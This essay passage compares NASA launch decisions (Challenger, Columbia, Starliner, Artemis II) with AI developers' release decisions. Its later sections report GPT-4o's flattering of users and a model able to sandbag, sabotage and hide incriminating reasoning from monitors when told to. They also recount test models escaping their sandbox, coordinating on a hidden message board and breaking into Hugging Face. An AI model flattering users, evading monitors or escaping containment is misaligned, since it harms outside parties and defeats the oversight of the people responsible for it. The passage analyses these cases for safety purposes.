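The exercise is poor evidence of how often experienced engineers would make the same choice with seven lives at stake. They might have studied the charts more carefully than students doing a class assignment. The exercise also changes the problem in two important ways.

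The failures charted in *Carter Racing* are actual engine failures, whereas the shuttle's damaged O-rings all came from flights that landed safely. The case therefore leaves out near misses, which Dillon and Tinsley studied. It also has no equivalent of the secondary O-ring.

The stakes also differ. Withdrawing from the race means a large loss, so a student who thinks failure is fairly unlikely has good reason to race. NASA's managers would have lost much less by waiting for warmer weather.

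### Seeing a choice as business

Other experiments bear on Mason's request that Lund put on his "management hat". *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of dilemmas in which people had to choose whether to cooperate. In the first two, people cooperated less under a weak system of penalties than under no penalties. The second study suggested that this was because penalties led people to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one.

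In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), Tenbrunsel reports that more than 94% of people who saw a decision as ethical behaved ethically, compared with about 44% of those who saw the same decision as a business one. She argues that calling the Challenger launch a management decision helped people lose sight of the ethical question, which was saving lives.

The gap between 94% and 44% is very large, but framing may not explain all of it. People who care more about behaving well may also be quicker to see an ethical issue. *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2022) addressed this by testing whether the frame itself causes people to misrepresent facts, and found that it does. It then identified three differences in how people think under the two frames: how much they weigh costs against benefits, how much they care about others, and how abstractly they think.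 The third deserves less trust than the other two because it comes from the same theory that did badly in the 2025 audit.

These experiments don't closely match Lund's situation. They compare a business frame with an ethical one, but Mason asked Lund to replace an engineering frame with a management one, and an engineer can lose sight of ethics too. They also measure whether people cooperate or tell the truth, whereas Lund had to judge whether a cold joint would seal. By Mason's account, the managers spent the caucus on that question, which would be surprising if they had stopped thinking about safety.

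Mason could still have influenced Lund in another way, by telling him that he was free to set aside his own engineers' advice. None of these studies gave engineers Thiokol's charts and asked half of them to decide as engineers and the other half as managers, which would be closer to Lund's situation.

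## Later NASA decisions made on inconclusive evidence

Investigators studied the Challenger decision in detail because seven people died. If the joint had held, the argument on the evening of 27 January would have left little record beyond some faxed charts, and no commission would have examined who bore the burden of proof. Disasters alone therefore can't show how often managers overrule worried engineers without harm, or how often caution proves unnecessary.

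Three later NASA decisions add a little to the sample. In 2003, managers decided not to look for damage to the shuttle Columbia, and its crew died. In 2024, NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its crew because it did not trust the thrusters, and the capsule landed safely. In 2026, NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon with a type of heat shield that had cracked on its previous flight, and they returned unharmed.

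### The foam that hit Columbia

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam the size of a large cooler broke off the External Tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

The main source is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). NASA's original design rules did not allow the external tank to shed debris, but it did so on most flights. The foam that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, near the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. The Board found that this ramp had lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to tell, or about 10 percent.

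One of those losses came in October 2002, two shuttle flights before Columbia's last. NASA had treated every earlier loss it noticed as an anomaly to resolve before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, and its deadline slipped until after two more flights. At the next readiness review, a manager argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the loss would not happen again. Its calculation included the right-hand ramp, where no one had ever observed foam loss, and left out three known losses from the left one.

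Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight, had attended that review without objecting. When she reread the argument five days after Columbia's launch, she wrote to her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". The Board concluded that she was mainly worried about whether the next shuttle could launch on time.

NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. Meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Senior officials told the Board there was no undue pressure, but the Board believed the workforce, who said there was.

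### Three requests for pictures

Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Over the next few days, engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military could have taken. Two managers began asking the Defense Department about getting them.

When Ham heard about this on the seventh day, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They said no, and NASA cancelled the request about 90 minutes after making it. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike. Nobody in the chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures could be.

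The engineers then heard that they needed to show a "mandatory need" for pictures of the damage. They couldn't define that term when the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked them about it. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they had to show that it was bad to get them. The Board found that managers had required the engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe, the reverse of NASA's usual rule.

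Lund had described the same reversal after Challenger, but only from memory, and Marshall's managers disputed it. The evidence for Columbia is better because much of it is emails and logs that people wrote before they knew the outcome. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board records that Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, remarked on the "echoes" of Challenger.

The engineers were also working far outside their test data. They estimated the damage to the heat-resistant tiles with Crater, a formula that had been checked against debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, but the engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated the damage from small pieces and did not account for a dense layer at the bottom of each tile.

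For the carbon panels on the front edge of Columbia's wing, engineers had only tests with ice. Based on these tests, debris striking at more than 15 degrees would break through, and in one of the engineers' scenarios the foam struck a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that the foam would not penetrate because it was less dense than ice. Thiokol had similarly applied its O-ring erosion tests beyond the conditions they covered.

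Columbia's engineers dissented less firmly than Boisjoly and Thompson had. On 24 January they reported that they had found no threat to the flight, but they stressed their uncertainty. A manager summarised this aloud to Ham's team without showing their charts, and the minutes did not mention the foam. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, had written an email calling the refusal to request images "bordering on irresponsible". He showed a printout to a colleague but never sent the email, because he did not want to bypass his managers.

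### Whether pictures could have saved the crew

Ham had told her team that there was not much they could do about damage during the flight. Pictures are worth taking if their expected benefit, which is the chance of serious damage times the chance of fixing it times what is at stake, exceeds the resources they require. Ham had in effect assumed that the chance of fixing the damage was zero, and the Board found that nobody had checked this assumption.

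At the Board's request, NASA worked out afterwards what it could have done:

1. A spacewalk on the fifth day of the flight finds the hole.
2. The crew rests to breathe out less carbon dioxide, which makes the air filters last until 15 February.
3. Crews at Kennedy work around the clock to prepare the shuttle Atlantis, already due to fly on 1 March, and have it ready by 10 February.
4. Atlantis meets Columbia in orbit, and the seven astronauts cross over in spacesuits.

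The Board called a rescue by Atlantis challenging but feasible. It would have needed flawless preparation and a definite diagnosis within the first week, and it would have exposed Atlantis's crew of four to the same foam problem. NASA considered a repair in orbit much riskier. A rescue was far from certain, but NASA could have found out whether Columbia needed one with only some manoeuvring and lost time for experiments.

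### Starliner comes home empty

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a test flight of 8 to 14 days. It leaked helium, and five of its small steering thrusters failed on the approach to the space station, according to Particle News (2026). The capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre, but the crew and controllers regained control and docked.

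NASA then had to decide whether the thrusters would work on the way home. Ground tests suggested that Teflon seals had deformed in the heat and blocked the flow of propellant. Engineers couldn't take the actual thrusters apart because the thrusters were in orbit, in a section that burns up during the return. In this respect they knew less than Thiokol's engineers, who could examine recovered boosters.

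Boeing said publicly that its tests supported bringing the astronauts back in Starliner. Officials acknowledged that August that NASA's own experts disagreed about the remaining risk. NASA decided to return the capsule without a crew, saying that the uncertainty and the lack of agreement among experts did not meet its standards for carrying people. The burden of proof was therefore on those who wanted the astronauts aboard, and NASA could decide against them without proof that the thrusters would fail.

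Bill Nelson, the NASA administrator and former congressman who had flown on 61-C, announced the decision. He said that the losses of Challenger and Columbia had influenced him. This is some evidence that NASA had learned from the accidents, although officials would have reason to say so even if it had not.

NASA could choose caution more easily than usual because the astronauts had somewhere safe to wait and another way home. Even so, the decision stretched a trip of one or two weeks to about nine months, until NASA brought them back on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Boeing also lost the chance to show that Starliner could complete a mission with a crew.

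Starliner landed safely in New Mexico in September 2024, and Wilmore and Williams would presumably have survived if they had been aboard. This doesn't show that NASA was too careful. Suppose someone thought the chance of losing the capsule was equally likely to be 1 in 20 or 1 in 200. A risk of 1 in 20 would have been a very good reason to keep the astronauts off, but a safe landing would still have been 95 percent likely. At 1 in 200, it would have been 99.5 percent likely. Because these figures are so close, the safe landing should lower the probability that the risk was 1 in 20 only from 50 to 49 percent.

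### What NASA's review of Starliner found

In February 2026 NASA published an investigation of the Starliner flight and classified it as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) noted that Challenger and Columbia are in the same category. The category is broad, though. Nobody was hurt, and NASA based the classification on the loss of manoeuvrability and financial damage.

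The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and cultural problems. Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) reports that they also described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, said that the hardware was not the most troubling failure.

Isaacman also said that NASA had wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and had let that goal influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during the mission and just after it. NASA therefore chose to return Starliner empty despite some pressure to bring the crew home in it. But the findings make NASA's handling of Starliner look worse than that decision alone suggests. NASA had put two people aboard even though the capsule had had problems on its flights without a crew. The most dangerous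 moment came during the approach to the station, before NASA had to decide how to bring them home.

### The heat shield on Artemis II

NASA first sent its Orion capsule around the Moon in 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. Orion's heat shield has 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that is supposed to char and wear away gradually, but pieces of the charred layer broke off in 103 places.

EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) describes the cause NASA identified. Orion had returned by a skip entry, in which a capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again, then makes its final descent. Avcoat gives off gas when heated. During the skip, the gas could not escape quickly enough, so pressure built up and cracked the material.

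For Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, NASA kept the existing type of heat shield and changed the return path. Orion would descend slightly more steeply and travel a shorter distance through the atmosphere, leaving less time for gas to build up. NASA supported this plan with tests in arc jets, machines that blast samples with extremely hot gas.

The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist. He argued that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict how far it would spread, and that flying people based on that analysis repeated the reasoning behind the shuttle disasters. His objection was serious because ground tests can reproduce the heat on a small sample but not on a whole shield returning from the Moon, and nobody had flown this shield on the new path.

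Supporters of the flight had a proposed cause, experiments that tested it and a change designed to reduce it, as well as a record of safe returns. In 1986, Thiokol had a plausible explanation of how cold could impair the joint, but NASA launched without changing anything to counter it.

NASA's administrator, Isaacman, met Camarda and other outside experts in January 2026 to review the data. Camarda remained unconvinced, but Isaacman approved the shield. In the years after Artemis I, NASA's engineers had to justify using the shield again. Once the agency accepted their case, the burden of proof shifted to critics, who had to find a flaw large enough to reopen the decision. This put the critics closer to the position of Thiokol's engineers.

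The shield was already on the capsule, and replacing it would have delayed the mission by far more than a day. Another flight without a crew would have tested the new path directly, but it would have used up a Moon rocket and postponed the crewed mission. Even so, the difficulty of avoiding a risk doesn't make it acceptable, and Camarda thought NASA had not established how large the risk was.

### What the Moon flight tested

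Orion splashed down on 10 April 2026. According to NASA (2026), it entered the atmosphere within one mile per hour of the predicted speed and landed 2.9 miles from its target. Some people online said the heat shield had failed after seeing photographs of a white patch. Scripps News' *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online* (2026) reports that NASA said the patch matched its test results.

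In October, after further analysis, NASA (2026) confirmed that the heat shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes reports that the shield lost char in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

Artemis II's safe return is by itself almost as weak as evidence about the risk as Starliner's landing was, because even someone who feared a 1 in 20 chance of disaster would have expected the crew to survive. The damage count is much more informative. If trapped gas had caused the cracking, a shorter path should have reduced it, and the damage fell by about 90 percent. *NASA Releases Initial Artemis II Post-Flight Assessment* (Tianjiang Shuo, 2026) also reports that the smaller number and size of the lost pieces agreed with the arc-jet tests.

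This is good evidence that NASA had found the main cause, but it comes from comparing only two shields and is weaker evidence about the chance of a rare, severe failure. NASA has still changed the shield for Artemis III to make the blocks more uniform and let gas escape more consistently.

### What three cases can support

| | Columbia | Starliner | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to make their case | Engineers who wanted pictures | Those who wanted the crew aboard | NASA's engineers at first, then the critics |
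| Outside past experience? | Yes, foam 400 times larger than the test debris | Partly, a return after unexplained thruster failures | Yes, a new return path for this shield |
| How doubts reached the top | Through intermediaries, without the engineers' full reasons | Through an open disagreement among experts | In public and in a meeting with the administrator |
| Cost of caution | Some experiment time and perhaps a later next launch | About nine months in orbit instead of one or two weeks | Probably a long delay |
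| Outcome | Seven deaths | Safe landing, empty | Safe landing with a crew of four |

The three cases in the table can't establish that flights end well when doubters are heard and badly when doubters have to prove danger. The cases differ in several ways at once, and chance affected every outcome. They are also famous, and thousands of smaller decisions with similar doubts never became news.

Of the seven flights known to have lost foam from the left ramp, six landed safely and one, Columbia's last, killed its crew. That is a terrible rate, even though most of the flights survived. Someone who studied only the disaster might think that such a loss was usually fatal, while NASA's managers, who had seen only the safe landings, thought it was harmless.

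Selection can also distort the comparison in a less obvious way. Five of the seven foam losses were on Columbia, which suggested a problem with that orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the pattern probably came from uneven camera coverage. Cameras had captured the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 flights, but on only 14 of Discovery's 30.

In a near miss in 1988, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis during launch, and Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robot arm. Atlantis landed with 707 marks and one tile missing. Its commander later told the Board that hot gas might have burned through if the missing tile had not been over a thick aluminium plate. NASA was right to look for damage, which it later refused to do for Columbia, but engineers were still surprised by how bad the damage was.

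The cases are more useful for testing absolute claims. The reversed burden of proof recurred in the Columbia case 17 years later, with different people and a different part, so it was not peculiar to Marshall's booster managers in 1986. Starliner shows that NASA could act on an unresolved doubt, even when the contractor disagreed and the agency wanted the program to succeed. Artemis II makes a rule against ever flying outside past experience look too strict, because its new return path was probably safer than repeating the old one.

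These cases are not enough to estimate a rate. That would take a list of every readiness review at which an engineer raised a serious objection, including those followed by an uneventful flight, and a record of who had to prove what before anyone knew the result.

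## What AI developers' own records show about release decisions

When the largest AI developers release a model, they publish some of their test results and their reasons for releasing it. They do this for launches that go well too, so their records are a less skewed sample than a handful of famous spaceflights. But the developers choose what to include, and outsiders can rarely check what they leave out.

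### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

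Before the launch, OpenAI ran the update through fixed sets of test questions and let a small number of users try it, and both results looked good. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to it, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI had no launch test for it.

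OpenAI wrote that it then had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users who had tried the model liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

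The user trial was a poor test for sycophancy. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so a sycophantic model should get good ratings from users. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, and it uses the same kind of rating to judge trials. Training had probably pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly, and users in the trial then rated it highly. Only the testers had evidence that did not depend on whether users were pleased, but like Boisjoly they could not put a number on their concern.

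OpenAI did not name the person who made the decision or mention a deadline. Days before the rollback, an OpenAI employee boasted on X that the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly, and that "releases are accelerating". The post is evidence of pride in speed, but it doesn't establish that the testers would have won the argument with another week.

The admission is credible because it reflects badly on the company. But OpenAI wrote it knowing the outcome, which may make the testers' warning look clearer than it was. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they nearly always disliked something, overruling them was more reasonable than it now looks. Still, OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so users would have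 lost very little from a short delay.

OpenAI then changed its rules. Until April, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users, and the company had used tests for deception or made-up facts mainly to track progress. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even if user trials looked good and the evidence of a problem was only indirect or came from testers' impressions.

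### Stronger safeguards for an unconfirmed risk

The following month Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, released Claude Opus 4 without its staff having determined whether the model could seriously help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model needs stricter protections if it reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below one. People who want the weaker protections therefore have to show that the model is far enough below the threshold, and an inconclusive test counts against them.

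Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, but was applying them anyway. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said in an interview for TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but could not rule this out and wanted to "bias towards caution".

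The protections included software that checks conversations as they happen and blocks a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, mostly to prevent theft of the model. The protections used some extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions, but they did not stop the launch. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model had not needed the stricter standard, but the company started preparing early because it expected that a later model might. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, were still waiting for their resiliency tests when the cold weather arrived.

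Anthropic could take this precaution without missing the launch, so the Opus 4 decision is not evidence of what it would do if the only safe choice were to miss one. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the model needed the protections. Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

Because Anthropic writes its own safety policy, it could also revise a commitment before it came due. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 the company promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The version of the policy dated 14 May 2025 did not publicly define ASL-4, yet Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic may well have followed the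 rules in force at the time.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. This precaution is more expensive than adding safeguards, since it presumably means turning customers away.

### The written case for Astra

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. A model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

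On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Like Anthropic with Opus 4, the company acted before it was sure, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

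By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had rated the model Critical, the first to reach that level, and argued that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

The argument dealt with two dangers. Criminals might use Astra to attack computer systems, or Astra might attack them without anyone asking it to. Against both, OpenAI relied first on training the model to refuse or to stay within its instructions, and then on separate monitoring software to catch what training had missed. It also limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first. Most of its evidence compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

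| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when testers used tricks to get forbidden hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% | None |
| Warnings of more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
| Ability to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning | Baseline | Greater |

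The first three rows show large improvements, but they don't directly measure whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the trick requests. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. An attacker would still have to get past other safeguards, so 59% isn't the chance of a successful attack, but it makes those safeguards important.

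The zero in the second row also needs care, because no attempts in 100 tests is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. OpenAI had also designed this test after an earlier accident, so it was best suited to catching the same behaviour again. Six days after the launch, the company revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The revision also said that readers should take into account the evidence that the model can recognise when it is being tested. The correction was sensible, but it would have been more useful before the launch.

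The last row is the most awkward for OpenAI's case. The monitors work partly by reading the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that this method had become less dependable. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI answered that this happened mainly when people told the model to do it, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

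That answer is reasonable if the training works. But the monitors are there in case it doesn't, and they would then be watching a model that is better at hiding than the last one. OpenAI itself published this weakness on the day it launched the model, which is much more than NASA's top officials heard about the O-rings. Whether training and monitoring together were good enough was a matter of judgment. The written case puts no number on the Framework's standard of "sufficiently" low risk, and OpenAI judged its own work against that standard.

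Neither of the two September posts names the person who approved the release or gives a target date. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and were competing hard with each other and with Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). No document shows that this competition determined the release date, and OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. The outcome of the release is not yet known. Before the end of September, OpenAI had built always-on personal agents, called dots, on top of Astra, which expanded the model's uses and the range of problems its safeguards had to catch.

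### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The accident behind the second row happened in July 2026, during testing rather than after a release. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models, which did not include Astra, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

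OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, gives the main dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the June alert from the technical report:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw a model using an improvised message board, and models reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July problem did not know that the board existed |
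| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to models using the board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The models' activity crashed an internal service | Security staff closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
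| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, found that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July |

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face for information about the attack on 17 July. The inquiry suggests that OpenAI understood little about the attack, which its own models were carrying out.

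The warnings were spread among different people. On 27 June the on-call staff knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of the crash response did not. They treated the crash as a fault in one service and repaired that service, which was a sound fix for the problem as they understood it. Someone who had known about the May observation, the June alert and the crash would have had much better reason to ask whether the tests should continue at all. A group of specialists saw the behaviour and let it go on, which might look like normalization of deviance, though it lasted weeks rather than years.

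In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The appeal to hindsight is partly fair, because a company that monitors thousands of tests must get many alerts that come to nothing. OpenAI's account does not compare the June alert with those. But hindsight matters less for the July decision, because the models had already disabled a service by then and OpenAI could have found out at the time what else staff had noticed about them.

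An on-call engineer is well placed to judge whether a system is working, but not whether a pattern of behaviour makes further testing unsafe. A company can make a named person responsible for that second decision, send them every related alert, and agree beforehand what would stop the tests. OpenAI has since set up its monitoring of Astra to page people who can halt the work. It said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to incidents like this one.

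### Testing time and the people who left

The companies don't state in any of these accounts how long the safety tests took or whether staff asked for more time. That evidence comes mostly from employees, and some of it is anonymous. In 2024 one employee told *The Washington Post* that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi* reproduces the remark. In 2025 journalists reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Anonymous sources can speak more freely, but readers can't judge how much they saw or whether the tests they meant were important.

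David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

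He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

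OpenAI would probably agree in part with the first half of Robinson's argument. In its account of GPT-4o, it accepted that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it find problems. The dispute is about how much harm a failure does. OpenAI noticed the fault in GPT-4o within days and could restore the old model, although it could not undo the effects of any advice people had already acted on. In the Hugging Face case, it took about nine days to connect the break-in with its own models, and nobody could undo a theft of data. Robinson's argument is weak against quick releases in general, but much stronger against quick releases of models that can do serious damage before anyone notices.

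A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The record from August partly supports this. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, a response to failure of the kind Robinson described. The delay to Astra is better evidence for the company's claim, because it followed a test result and came before the model had caused any known harm. Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also mentions a release that OpenAI delayed over safety concerns. The spokesperson's reply does not address Robinson's point about everyday pace, since a company can stop for emergencies and still rush its ordinary launches.

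Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts within about a day.

Coxon's statement is weaker evidence about release decisions than Robinson's. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". That is a plausible prediction from somebody who knows the industry. Coxon probably meant what he said, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as strongly.

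Neither company replied immediately to the Associated Press, which noted that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Senior people at Anthropic then largely sided with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) discusses this reply together with Amodei's intention to keep building.

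Anthropic's leaders accepted much of Coxon's criticism and carried on, whereas Marshall's managers denied that they had been under pressure or had reversed the burden of proof. The leaders' agreement is good evidence that people inside the company take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that any particular release was rushed, because Coxon had not claimed that.

### Missing witnesses

OpenAI looks worse than Anthropic in most of these cases, but that may reflect what each company has published. OpenAI wrote detailed accounts of two of its mistakes. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In a comparison like this, a developer that never described a bad decision would appear to have made none. Tech Brew, summarising a report in *The New Yorker*, notes that an independent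 investigation into the allegations behind the 2023 attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not produce a written report.

The testimony is skewed in a different direction. People who think a launch was handled well seldom resign over it or write an essay about it. Those who leave may also join competitors. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists such departures, including that of John Schulman, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and went to Anthropic. Current employees who have doubts about a launch may keep quiet, as Ben Powers did at Marshall, though two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there.

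After Challenger, investigators could question Mulloy and McDonald in the same room about each other's accounts. Nobody has yet done this in public for an AI release. The closest equivalent is the official interest in the Hugging Face incident. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more information and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August. A subpoena can force a company to hand over information, but the public may not see any of it for a long time.

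OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, to work at its offices for a total of six days. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on how the models behaved between 7 and 13 July. It is therefore useful for checking OpenAI's account of the break-in, but much less useful for checking why staff let the tests continue in June.

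A permanent version of this arrangement may follow. On 12 September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies with the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised the same within hours, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). These evaluators could record who objected to a launch, and on what evidence, before anyone knew the outcome. The usefulness of these records would depend heavily on whether the evaluators could publish them without the company's consent. METR and Redwood Research had to work with OpenAI's redactions, although they said these removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

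## How far the Challenger case applies to AI release decisions

There has been no public inquiry into an AI release, so any comparison with Challenger rests partly on argument. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make the fullest published case that AI companies are drifting towards disaster as NASA did. Among the briefer comparisons, *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025) observes that NASA reset its approach only after a disaster, though the loss of Columbia 17 years later suggests that the reset didn't last.

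### Four mechanisms and a test

Barkett and colleagues compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms behind these accidents and believe that all four are now at work in AI companies:

| Mechanism | Example from the accidents | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | The shuttle's slipping launch schedule | Competition makes safety tests look like obstacles |
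| False assurance from prior success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | A release without disaster seems to vindicate both the model and its tests |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings at Three Mile Island never reached people who could act on them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weakened oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety policies |

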